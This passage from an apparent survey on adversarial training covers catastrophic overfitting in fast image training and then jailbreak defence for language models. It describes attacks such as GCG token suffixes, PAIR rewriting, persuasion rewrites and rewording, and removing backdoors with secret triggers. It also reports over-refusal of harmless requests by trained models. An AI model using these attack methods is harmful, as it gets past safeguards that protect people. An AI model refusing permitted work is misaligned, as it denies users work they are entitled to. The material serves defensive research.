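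However, LIET's accuracy on unaltered images is lower by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 7.2 on CIFAR-100 and 3.3 on Tiny ImageNet. Its robustness ranking also depends on the test attack. On CIFAR-10, LIET leads PGD with averaging by 55.97% to 54.17% under PGD-50 but trails it under AutoAttack. Although a coarse attack may be enough for training, testing with one can favour networks trained that way.

The older methods did worse than their original results suggested. On Tiny ImageNet, replaying minibatches gave lower accuracy than plain FGSM. On CIFAR-10, random-start FGSM was more than seven points behind PGD with averaging, a wider gap than Wong and colleagues had found.

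The benchmark covers only images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, a single radius for each dataset, and networks far smaller than the most robust CIFAR-10 models. The adversarially trained CLIP model described earlier offers some indirect support for coarse attacks at larger scale, since it used only two to four attack steps at a radius of 4/255. But that is still more than one step, and the difference could matter at larger radii.

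Some of the fast methods are also unreliable. NuAT was the best of them on CIFAR-10 but came last on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. ELLE, which encourages the loss to be locally linear, averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would give those figures.

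## Catastrophic overfitting: how single-step training fails

A network trained with FGSM can become more robust for many epochs and then lose nearly all of its robustness within a single epoch, while its accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. This collapse, called catastrophic overfitting, is the main reason to doubt that a rough approximation of the inner maximum is enough. It is easy to miss because the training loss looks normal throughout.

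### The collapse, batch by batch

Most records of the collapse come from tests at the end of each epoch, which are too far apart to show how it unfolds. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, therefore saved a checkpoint every 100 batches while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at a radius of 8/255. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%.

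Pan also measured the cosine of the angle between the training attack and a PGD attack, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Over the same 100 batches, the cosine fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the single step no longer pointed toward the perturbations that many steps would find. In a run where a copy of the model was saved every 25 batches, the drop in robustness took only 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch.

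A weak test can miss the collapse. While PGD-10 was defeating the network, measured accuracy under an attack with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%. This is gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail because the gradients don't lead to the adversarial examples that still exist.

The images failed at different times. About 16% of the previously robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and early failures tended to have smaller margins before the collapse (median 1.02, against 1.62 for the rest). In a second, independently trained network, the images failed in a similar order.

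In robust overfitting, robustness on test images declines gradually while the robust training loss keeps falling, so a gap opens between training and test images. Catastrophic overfitting instead opens a gap between accuracy under one attack and accuracy under another. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that FGSM accuracy jumped on both training and test images. It also found the collapse in training with a one-step version of another attack, DeepFool, so the problem isn't limited to FGSM.

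Catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting may still have something in common. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that networks lose features shared by several classes in both, gradually in robust overfitting and almost completely in catastrophic overfitting. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a remedy for catastrophic overfitting did not stop robustness from declining slightly in longer training, which suggests that the two need separate treatment.

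### Loss of local linearity

FGSM finds the exact inner maximum if the input gradient is the same throughout the perturbation set. To test how closely this holds, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation radius. When their ResNet-18 collapsed, around epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until the collapse, the average PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the FGSM loss.

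They saw the same collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, trained at 10/255. One of the filters had become an edge detector, which amplifies fine noise. Even a small random change to the image then switched many ReLU units on or off, which changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the problem to particular filters.

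This explains why the attack fails, but not why training produces weights that make it fail. In experiments with a simple network, *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) found that high local linearity might be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary.

### Overfitting to one step size

Teymourian and colleagues tested collapsed networks at radii other than the one used in training. Under FGSM, an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network had 38.17% accuracy at a radius of 3/255, 91.33% at 5/255 and 58.07% at 9/255. Under PGD, its accuracy was below 0.2% at all three. A larger step in the same direction could therefore reduce accuracy much less than a smaller one. They call this epsilon overfitting, because training has lowered the loss only at the distances where the training attack places its examples. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training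 through Local Linearization* (2022) describes the same pattern as a distortion of the decision boundary.

For example, let t be the distance moved in the attack direction, as a fraction of the radius, and suppose the margin is

m(t) = 1 − 6t + 6t².

At t = 0 the margin is 1 and falling, so FGSM takes the full step to t = 1, where the margin is 1 again and the prediction is correct. At t = 0.5, however, the margin is −0.5 and the network misclassifies the input. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches this point in two steps and stays there because the slope is zero. FGSM training updates the weights using only the point at t = 1, so it does not train on the misclassified point.

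Teymourian and colleagues argue that this distortion arises when the perturbations are large and vary too little in size or direction. Results with larger random starts support this. N-FGSM adds noise of up to 2ε to each pixel, takes a step of ε and does not clip the perturbation to the radius. The root-mean-square change per pixel is then about 1.53ε, compared with ε for plain FGSM, but training is far more stable. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation that random starts help by shortening the perturbation cannot account for this.

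Other experiments suggest that variety is not essential. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reduced the step of plain FGSM from 8/255 to 7/255 without adding randomness. With early stopping, robust accuracy rose from 36.35% to 45.35%, about the same as the 45.60% they got with a random start. They also changed PGD-10 so that it always moved every pixel by exactly 8/255. The network still reached 50.64%, so a fixed perturbation size does no harm when PGD uses ten steps to find the direction.

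Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, adapts the step size during training and varies it at random from pixel to pixel. On PathMNIST, a set of small tissue images from colorectal cancer research, removing the random variation lowered accuracy under PGD-10 by only 0.2 percentage points, while removing the adaptation lowered it by 28. Keeping the step short enough for the curvature of the loss seems to matter most.

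### A shortcut through the perturbation

FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label. A network could learn to use this information instead of the image. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

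To test the idea, they kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and added a loss term that pushes each image's perturbation away from its class average. At a radius of 16/255, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM ended at 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50 without the extra term and 21.00% with it. The term also prevented the collapse on CIFAR-100.

A shortcut of this kind would explain why accuracy under FGSM can rise above accuracy on unaltered images, because the altered images contain an extra clue. It also fits an experiment reported in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), where giving each training image a simple pattern that revealed its class made networks collapse at smaller radii than usual.

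The evidence for a common trigger within each class is weaker. Many different penalties prevent the collapse, so the success of one is little evidence of the cause. In Zhao and colleagues' own comparison, FGSM perturbations for images of the same class were less alike than PGD perturbations, the opposite of what a shared trigger would suggest. They suggest that PGD may find more meaningful directions, which also resemble each other.

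They also found that collapsed networks have a few weights very far from their layer's average. A penalty on these outliers kept all three of their runs robust at 16/255, while an ordinary penalty on large weights did not. Pan's measurements suggest that the change is spread more widely across the weights. Restoring the most-changed groups of weights raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

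### Weight drift

Pan's explanation starts with the path the weights take. The running average of the weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 while the accuracy of the current weights collapsed. Pan then tested points along a straight path from the average to the current weights, recomputing the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path. On paths that ended at collapsed weights, accuracy under PGD-10 lost 69–77% of its value, mostly in about the last third of the path.

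Pan concludes that the gradient has almost no component in this direction, so noise from the minibatches can move the weights along it and nothing moves them back. This is consistent with the earlier *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021), which prevented the collapse, even with larger steps and radii, by restricting the weights to a subspace.

The 7.5% figure may make the path look flatter than it is. Pan's training protocol uses label smoothing, which spreads 40% of the target probability over the classes, so the loss cannot fall below about 1.4. Random guessing gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. A 7.5% change in a loss of 1.9 is about 0.14, which is a sixth of the range from 1.4 to 2.3 if the measured loss includes the smoothing. This is still small compared with the drop in robustness.

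Noise alone is also a poor explanation for why every run collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. Pan acknowledges that under plain FGSM the drift has a persistent bias, which eventually shifts the average too. The average may have stayed robust during the collapse partly because it covers about five epochs and so lags behind. But in seven of the 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed in Pan and Yao's benchmark, the average never collapsed. On CIFAR-100, it collapsed in all nine runs whose records allow a check.

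These explanations are largely compatible because they describe different parts of the event. Local linearity and epsilon overfitting concern the loss around an image, the shortcut concerns what the network gains from the perturbation, and drift concerns how the weights reach the collapse. They disagree about whether the training loss pushes the weights towards the collapse. The jump in FGSM accuracy from 43.5% to 86.7% suggests that the training loss favours the collapse strongly once it is under way, while Pan's paths suggest that it does so only slightly near the start. A weak, biased drift may bring the weights to the point where the collapse begins, and the shortcut may then keep them from coming back.

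### Radius, data and number of steps

On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM trained a ResNet-18 successfully up to a radius of 6/255. A random start raised this limit to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the methods they compared performed about equally only up to 4/255.

On ImageNet, by contrast, plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, the random-start version collapsed after three epochs, but plain FGSM did not. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not have the resources to repeat these runs with several random seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance.

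Whether single-step training fails depends on the kind of image as well as the radius. In Teymourian and colleagues' tests at a radius of 8/255, N-FGSM had 48.73% accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10, but with the same settings it had 1.90% under AutoAttack on PathMNIST. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) grouped the CIFAR-10 training images by the size of their input gradients and trained on each group separately. As the step size increased, training collapsed first on the groups with large gradients.

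Architecture seems to affect when collapse happens more than whether it can happen. The network with four filters collapsed, so depth isn't required, and Zhao and colleagues saw collapse in both residual networks they tested. SORA's estimate of the best step size also varied between architectures trained on the same data.

Training with more than one attack step can fail in the same way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that two-step PGD and training with replayed minibatches both collapse, although at larger radii than FGSM. They set each step of two-step PGD to half the radius, so at a radius of 16/255 each step was 8/255, longer than the 6/255 at which FGSM still worked. Their PGD-10 used steps of a fifth of that radius, or 3.2/255, and did not collapse. The length of each step may therefore matter more than the number of steps.

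### Warning signs

In Pan's runs, the cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. Measuring this similarity requires a multi-step attack, which single-step training is meant to avoid.

Teymourian and colleagues propose a measure called PertAlign, the cosine similarity between the gradient used to make the perturbation and the input gradient at the perturbed image. It takes almost no extra computation, because the backward pass for the weight update can also supply the second gradient. In the example above, the slope of the margin goes from −6 at the start to +6 after the full step, so the gradient has reversed. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated at around batch 3,825.

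Checking once per epoch can miss both signals. Pan tried several statistics based on per-epoch records, and they gave a warning before only 3 of 11 collapses.

### Remedies and their cost

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. The penalty contains an input gradient, so computing its gradient with respect to the weights requires backpropagating through a backward pass. On their hardware, this made FGSM training three times slower. GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at radii up to 32/255. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, however, all three GradAlign runs at 16/255 ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD, so the protection depends on the training settings.

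The table compares GradAlign with other methods on CIFAR-10. The figures come from Pan and Yao's benchmark, except those in the fourth row, which Pan obtained with the same protocol.

| Training method | Time | Share of PGD's time | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, plain | 1,996 s | 28% | 37.28% |
| N-FGSM | 1,941 s | 28% | 47.77% |
| GradAlign | 5,612 s | 80% | 47.99% |
| Output matching with weight resets | about 3,780 s | 54% | 50.45% |
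| PGD, weight averaging | 7,027 s | 100% | 50.49% |

GradAlign uses up nearly three quarters of the time that FGSM saves over PGD, and the models it trains are still 2.5 percentage points less robust than those trained with PGD. N-FGSM matches GradAlign's robustness, to within the variation between seeds, in about a third of the time.

*Make Some Noise* (2022), which introduced N-FGSM, treats the noise as data augmentation rather than part of the attack, so N-FGSM doesn't clip the result to the radius. The noise adds almost no computation, but it doesn't always prevent the collapse. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that N-FGSM still fails at larger radii, although Teymourian and colleagues got 29.23% from it at 16/255.

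SORA shortens the step when the loss curves too much. Let g be the input gradient at the start of the attack, g′ the gradient after a step of size α, and p the sign of g. The slope of the loss in the direction p is ‖g‖₁ at the start and p·g′ after the step. If the loss is quadratic, the slope changes at a constant rate and reaches zero at

α* = α / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁).

In the earlier example, if the loss is the negative of the margin, its slope goes from 6 to −6 after a step of 1. The ratio of the slopes is −1, so α* = 1/2, which is exactly where the loss is highest.

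For training, Teymourian and colleagues simplify the rule so that it needs no extra passes:

1. Keep a moving average of the ratio p·g′/‖g‖₁ over earlier batches.
2. Divide 0.02 by one minus this average to get α*, and cap it at 2ε.
3. Draw the step for each pixel value at random between 0 and α*.

At a radius of 8/255, the step starts to shrink when the average ratio falls below about 0.68. On CIFAR-10 this almost never happened after the first few batches, so the adaptive part had little effect. SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 was 48.64%, almost the same as N-FGSM's. At 16/255, SORA's robust accuracy was 2.1 points lower than N-FGSM's, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 6.5 points higher.

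On PathMNIST, the step size changed throughout training, and SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 1.90% for N-FGSM. The comparison somewhat favours SORA, because Teymourian and colleagues used PathMNIST to choose two of SORA's settings. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST to 37.08%, still below SORA's 45.56%, but lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 39.84%. GradAlign failed on PathMNIST at all five penalty strengths tested.

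Pan's remedy is to reset the weights. At the end of each epoch, the program measures accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images, which the benchmark already does to choose the final model. If accuracy is more than 8 percentage points below its best so far, it replaces the current weights with their running average. Healthy runs never fell more than 6.5 points below their best, while the first bad epoch of a collapse was always at least 9.6 points below. With a threshold of 10 points, the check missed that first epoch in one run, the weights were reset to an average that had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 8 points, the same run reached 50.61%.

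Resetting works only if the average stays robust. The average loses its robustness under plain FGSM, so resetting gave only 38.34%. Pan therefore combined resetting with two penalties on the difference between the network's outputs for the original and altered images. These penalties require extra forward passes, so a run takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the best earlier single-step methods and about 2 hours for PGD.

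The combination matched PGD with averaging on CIFAR-10 and slightly beat it on CIFAR-100 (27.15% to 26.90%) and Tiny ImageNet (20.47% to 19.77%). None of the runs behind the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet averages used a reset, so resets don't explain those gains. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with them enabled, but only one of the latter four triggered any. Pan notes that four successes are statistically consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%.

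### When a coarse attack is still enough

Single-step training needs little protection against catastrophic overfitting at small radii. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared methods from plain FGSM to PGD-10 on CIFAR-10, and all of them produced almost equally robust models at radii up to 6/255. Even at 8/255, FGSM finds nearly as high a loss as PGD for many epochs.

The accuracy of an attack depends on the weights, which training keeps changing. An update can lower the training loss by making the network more robust or by making the attack fail to find strong perturbations, and a single-step attack provides no way to distinguish the two. The weights change little in a single update, but 75 updates are enough for robustness to collapse. A coarse attack therefore needs a safeguard at larger radii or on unfamiliar data, and comparisons of training time with PGD should include the time the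 safeguard takes.

The time lost to failed runs also counts. Without resets, Pan's method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. At that rate, getting one good network would take 2.1 hours on average, slightly longer than a single PGD run. Teymourian and colleagues similarly argue that a method is no longer fast if it needs several tuning runs to find settings that work.

Checking robustness during training does not always catch a failure. In one of Pan's collapsed runs, accuracy under PGD-10 on the held-out images stayed at 59.2% until the end, and the attack directions still agreed, but the network had only 7.57% accuracy under AutoAttack on the test images.

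## The inner maximisation when the input is text

Image attacks change pixels slightly by following a gradient, but a language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can replace one token with another but can't change a token slightly, so the inner maximisation becomes a search over combinations of tokens. If the attacker may add 20 tokens to a prompt, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000^20 possible additions, or about 10^94. Trying them all would find the exact maximum, but at a billion trials per second this would take about 3 × 10^77 years.

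Gradients still give some guidance. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and an attacker can compute how the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. Consider a toy vocabulary of three tokens with one-number embeddings of −1, 0 and 2, and an attacker who wants to maximise e − e². The slope at e = 0 is 1, so the gradient predicts that switching from that token to the one at 2 will raise the value by 2. The value instead falls from 0 to −2, because the slope at 0 is a good guide only to small changes. A discrete attack therefore has to run the model to test its candidates. An attack that could choose any number would reach a value of 0.25 at e = 0.5, which is higher than any token gives, but no token has that embedding.

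### What counts as the worst prompt

In image classification, each image has a correct label, and the perturbation must be too small to change that label. A chatbot has no single correct answer to a prompt, and an attacker can rewrite the prompt completely as long as the model does something harmful in response. Such a prompt is called a jailbreak. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes the requirement in terms of the model's output, which should not contain harmful content, whatever the prompt.

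To turn this into a loss, researchers collect harmful requests and pair each with a harmful response and a refusal. The attack searches for the prompt that makes the harmful response most probable. Training then lowers the probability of that response and raises the probability of the refusal. A third term rewards good answers to ordinary requests, because a model could otherwise do well on the first two by refusing everything.

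This objective is only a proxy for harm. A prompt can elicit harmful text in other words while the example response stays improbable, so the loss does not always show whether the model has failed, as is also the case for image classifiers with many classes. Danskin's theorem also covers only part of the training loss, because the attack maximises the probability of the harmful response, which training lowers, but does not minimise the probability of the refusal. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) considered using a separate attack for each of the two terms but left it for later work because of the extra computation.

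### Discrete search in the training loop

R2D2, introduced in *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), was the first method to improve robustness substantially by searching over tokens during training. It uses an attack called GCG, which adds a string of tokens to the request. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist single-token replacements, runs the model on them and keeps the best. One attack on a model with 7 billion weights took 20 minutes on an A100 GPU, far too long to repeat from scratch at every update.

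Mazeika and colleagues therefore borrowed an idea from the replayed minibatches of Shafahi and colleagues and kept a pool of 180 unfinished attacks:

1. Pick eight attacks from the pool at random.
2. Improve each with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Update the weights on the results.
4. After every 50 updates, restart a fifth of the pool to keep it varied.

Over 500 updates, an attack that was never restarted would get about 110 search steps on average, while a full GCG attack in later tests takes 500 steps. R2D2 therefore trains on a rough approximation of the maximum, even by the standards of discrete search. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU hours. Starting every attack from scratch would have taken about ten times as many, roughly 1,300 GPU hours, for the attacks alone.

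GCG succeeded against the resulting model in 5.9% of cases, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. The model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, while a comparable model scored 6.5. Protection was weaker against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

Xhonneux and colleagues later found a larger loss of usefulness that the usual benchmarks had missed. Many of those benchmarks omit chat formatting, and with it the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests. It refused to tell a story when the request was phrased as a command, but told one when the wording was more polite. It had apparently learned to recognise the grammar of the harmful training examples.

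### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked the embeddings instead of searching over tokens. Their method, CAT, perturbs the embedding of each token in a harmful request, taking ten gradient steps to make the harmful response more probable while limiting each perturbation's Euclidean length to ε. This is essentially PGD, with ε set at 5–10% of the average length of an embedding.

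The small ball that the embedding attack searches probably contains no other token's embedding, and the attack never adds tokens. Its result is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the harm that adding 20 tokens could do, so only experiments can show whether the robustness carries over to discrete attacks.

In the experiments, robustness to embedding attacks carried over at least partly to discrete attacks. CAT made five models with 2 to 7 billion weights considerably more robust on average to GCG, PAIR and a third discrete attack. The same fine-tuning without any attack, tried on one model, did not improve robustness. Training with one attack step gave about as much robustness as training with ten, but reduced usefulness slightly more. The loss under the embedding attack had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss under GCG across models, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies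 that only four models were included.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gave the first theoretical explanation of why this works. Fu and Wang studied a one-layer transformer with linear attention that learns regression tasks from examples in its prompt. For this model, they proved an upper limit on the error under attacks on the original inputs. The limit falls as the embedding radius used in training grows, but it also depends on how much the embedding matrix stretches different directions. If the matrix stretches one direction tenfold, an embedding radius of 1 covers an input change of only 0.1 in that direction. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on uneven stretching. Their theorem covers only the linear model, but the penalty also improved the balance between robustness and usefulness in tests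 on six real language models.

### Perturbing the hidden activations

Latent adversarial training moves the attack further into the network, to the activations that one layer passes to the next. It targets activations because they represent text more abstractly, so one perturbation may stand in for many different prompts. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses PGD to perturb the activations at four evenly spaced layers at once, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer, to steer the model towards a specific harmful response.

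They combined this with an embedding attack and trained Llama 3 8B. GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Much of the gain against GCG came from refusal training alone, which used no attacks and lowered GCG's success rate to 3.9%, but raised PAIR's to 14.3%.

Latent attacks are especially useful when a search over tokens will almost certainly fail. A backdoored model behaves harmfully when the prompt contains a secret trigger, which can be any string. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove five such backdoors without knowing the triggers, and used a reward model to score how harmless the answers to triggered prompts were. For one backdoor, ordinary preference training raised the score from −10.1 to −4.3, while adding latent attacks raised it to 2.5.

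However, the method was hard to tune, since results depended on the choice of data, layers and perturbation size. All the models had fewer than 10 billion weights.

### What each update costs

The table compares the three substitutes. The pass counts come from Xhonneux and colleagues. The relative computation for a whole run on Llama 2 7B comes from Sheshadri and colleagues, who counted all forward and backward passes.

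| Method | What the attack changes | Forward / backward passes per attack | Computation relative to refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Tokens in an added string | 2,565 / 5 | 6,558 |
| Embedding attack | Embeddings of the request | 10 / 10 | 9 |
| Embedding and latent attack | Embeddings and four hidden layers | not reported | 9 |

For a single attack, discrete search takes 128.5 times as many passes as an embedding attack. Over whole training runs, Xhonneux and colleagues report a ratio of 299, but this compares R2D2 with CAPO, their second method. By their totals, R2D2 took about 708 times as many passes as CAT, close to the 729 in the table.

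The gap in GPU time is usually much smaller. Sheshadri and colleagues found that R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU hours as their method. In the training times collected in *MixAT* (2025), R2D2 took 128 GPU hours and CAT about 13. One likely reason is that each GCG step tests about 500 independent candidates, so a GPU can process many of them together. R2D2 needs only five search steps in sequence, while CAT needs ten. The runs also differed in length and batch size. Discrete search still takes more compute, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives this as the reason for using embedding attacks.

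### Training on short additions

Another way to reduce the work is to train on shorter additions than the model will face. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, analysed the same kind of linear transformer and proved a limit on its error under attack. The part of the limit that depends on both lengths is proportional to

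M_test² / M_train⁴ = (√M_test / M_train)⁴,

where M_train is the number of adversarial items added in training and M_test the number added in the attack. If the attack grows from 30 items to 120, training therefore needs only twice as many items to keep this term the same. To make the problem solvable, they replaced the inner maximum with an upper bound, much as certified training does.

They then trained five real models on GCG additions of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with additions of up to 120. Training on 20 tokens lowered the success rate by at least 30% in every experiment. For all five models, GCG's success rate rose with √M_test / M_train, with correlations above 0.7. The pattern was less reliable for attacks not used in training. On Llama 3 8B, for example, the correlation was 0.26 for one such attack and zero for another.

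Shortening the added text reduces training time much less than it reduces the search space. Going from 5 tokens to 50 raises the number of possible additions from about 10^23 to 10^235, but training time for Vicuna-7B only doubled, from 10.2 hours to 20.4. GCG takes a fixed number of steps regardless of length, so a longer addition mainly means more text to process at each step.

Training on longer additions also didn't improve protection against rewriting. The rewriting attack PAIR succeeded against Vicuna-7B 84% of the time before training, 42% after training on 20-token additions and 55% after training on 50-token additions. Searching one perturbation set more thoroughly doesn't help much if the attacker uses a different one.

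### Mixing discrete and continuous attacks

MixAT addresses this problem. It first rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, which takes little computation, and then runs an embedding attack around the rewritten version. Half of the training batches use rewritten requests and half use the originals.

*MixAT* also compares earlier methods under the same conditions, using 40 harmful requests and seven kinds of attack, including making the request directly. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B. A request counts as broken if at least one attack succeeds. The third column gives the share of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest that the model answered, which is a check for excessive refusal.

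| Training method | Requests broken | Harmless requests answered | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| CAT | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| Latent, version 1 | 97.5% | 93.2% | $8 |
| Latent, version 2 | 52.5% | 38.4% | $8 |
| Rewritten requests only | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

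Neither rewriting nor embedding attacks alone worked nearly as well as the combination. The second latent version looks better than it is, because its MMLU accuracy fell to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. On larger models, however, MixAT's robustness came with a much greater loss of usefulness. With Qwen2.5-14B, attacks succeeded on 15% of the harmful requests, but the model answered only 40.4% of the harmless ones, down from 99.2% before training.

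All these figures are rough because there were so few test requests. The 15% for MixAT on Zephyr-7B is six requests out of 40, which is consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 29%. Results also vary between laboratories. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that PAIR succeeded against R2D2 in 40% of cases and against their own Zephyr model in 10%. *MixAT* reports 7.5% and 42.5% for the same published models, which reverses the ranking.

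### Attackers that adapt during training

The training attacks have to be updated as the model changes. When MixAT generated them all in advance against the original model, the share of requests on which an attack succeeded roughly doubled. For Zephyr-7B it was 25% instead of 12.5%, and for Llama 3 8B it was 52.5% instead of 25%.

A trained attacker can generate adversarial prompts without a new search for each one. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains an attacking and a defending language model against each other. The defender was 17.33% more robust than one trained against a fixed attacker. The attacker's prompts also stayed varied, while those of an attacker trained alone became steadily less varied. This method replaces the inner maximisation with a second learning problem, so how close the attacks come to the worst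 case depends on how well the attacker has learned.

### More computation on both sides

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how robustness changes when both attacker and defender use more computation. They mainly tested language models turned into classifiers, such as spam filters, because a wrong label is easier to identify than a harmful answer. The models had between 7.6 million and 14 billion weights, and the researchers used GCG for adversarial training.

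On the spam task, before adversarial training, an attack using 0.0001% of the computation of a model's original training succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the original training computation, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation in total because each example required more.

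However, attacks gained more from extra computation than defences did. For every model size in the spam experiment, when the defender doubled the computation for adversarial training, the attacker could restore a 2% success rate with less than double the computation. This compares growth rates rather than total computation, which the defender spends once in training and the attacker spends again for each prompt. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that the defender could eventually gain the advantage. They also note that embedding or latent attacks might shift the balance, because GCG is an inefficient way to produce training examples.

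Size alone does not reliably protect a model from attack. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within families of models with 7 to 70 billion weights. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) and *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reached similar conclusions for newer models.

Howe and colleagues call adversarial training an industry-standard approach, but add that leading developers probably also use other defences, such as models that screen inputs and outputs. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues described filtering as the most widely used defence in deployed systems. Both groups are outside researchers, and neither specifies which kind of inner maximisation, if any, the developers use. The robustness of a commercial chatbot is therefore weak evidence for any of the training methods above.

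### Stronger and unfamiliar attacks

The substitutes that take less compute protect models fairly well against attacks that resemble those used in training, and less well against others. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, training against strings added at the end of a prompt protected larger models well against strings placed slightly earlier, but no model was reliably robust to strings placed at the start.

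Tests with a fixed set of attacks also tend to overstate robustness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that researchers no longer test most language-model defences against strong attacks adapted to them, and that such attacks get past the defences. The leading models tested in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) resisted most attacks, but adaptive search accounted for most of those that succeeded. MixAT's 15% is therefore best read as a lower limit on the share of requests for which a determined attacker could succeed.

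Hu and colleagues point out that adversarially trained models can refuse a carefully optimised attack but comply when someone rewords or translates the same request, which requires no search. They distinguish two sources of error: training may fail to find the worst perturbation around a training prompt, and the training prompts may cover too little of the language people use. In their view, current methods deal well with the first and neglect the second.

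Hu and colleagues address this with a diffusion language model, which can generate prompts likely to lead to a given response. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 most effective. They then ran embedding attacks around these 1,600 prompts, and report substantially more robust models than earlier methods produced.

They also proved that the robust loss on generated prompts differs from the loss on real ones by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible size of the loss and ε, between 0 and 1, measures how far the generated prompts differ from real ones. The bound is uninformative when ε is close to 1, because two losses of size at most M cannot differ by more than 2M anyway. For open-ended language, ε may well be that large, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem that wider coverage helps. Either way, even an exact inner maximisation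 protects the model only near the prompts in the training set.

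## Whether robust learning needs more data

A model that is robust around its training examples may not be robust around new ones, and this depends partly on the number of training examples. A simple mathematical model and many experiments on images suggest that robust learning needs more examples than standard learning. However, two papers in August and September 2026 proved that, in the worst case, robust learning needs at most a constant factor times as many examples as standard learning.

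### One example or many

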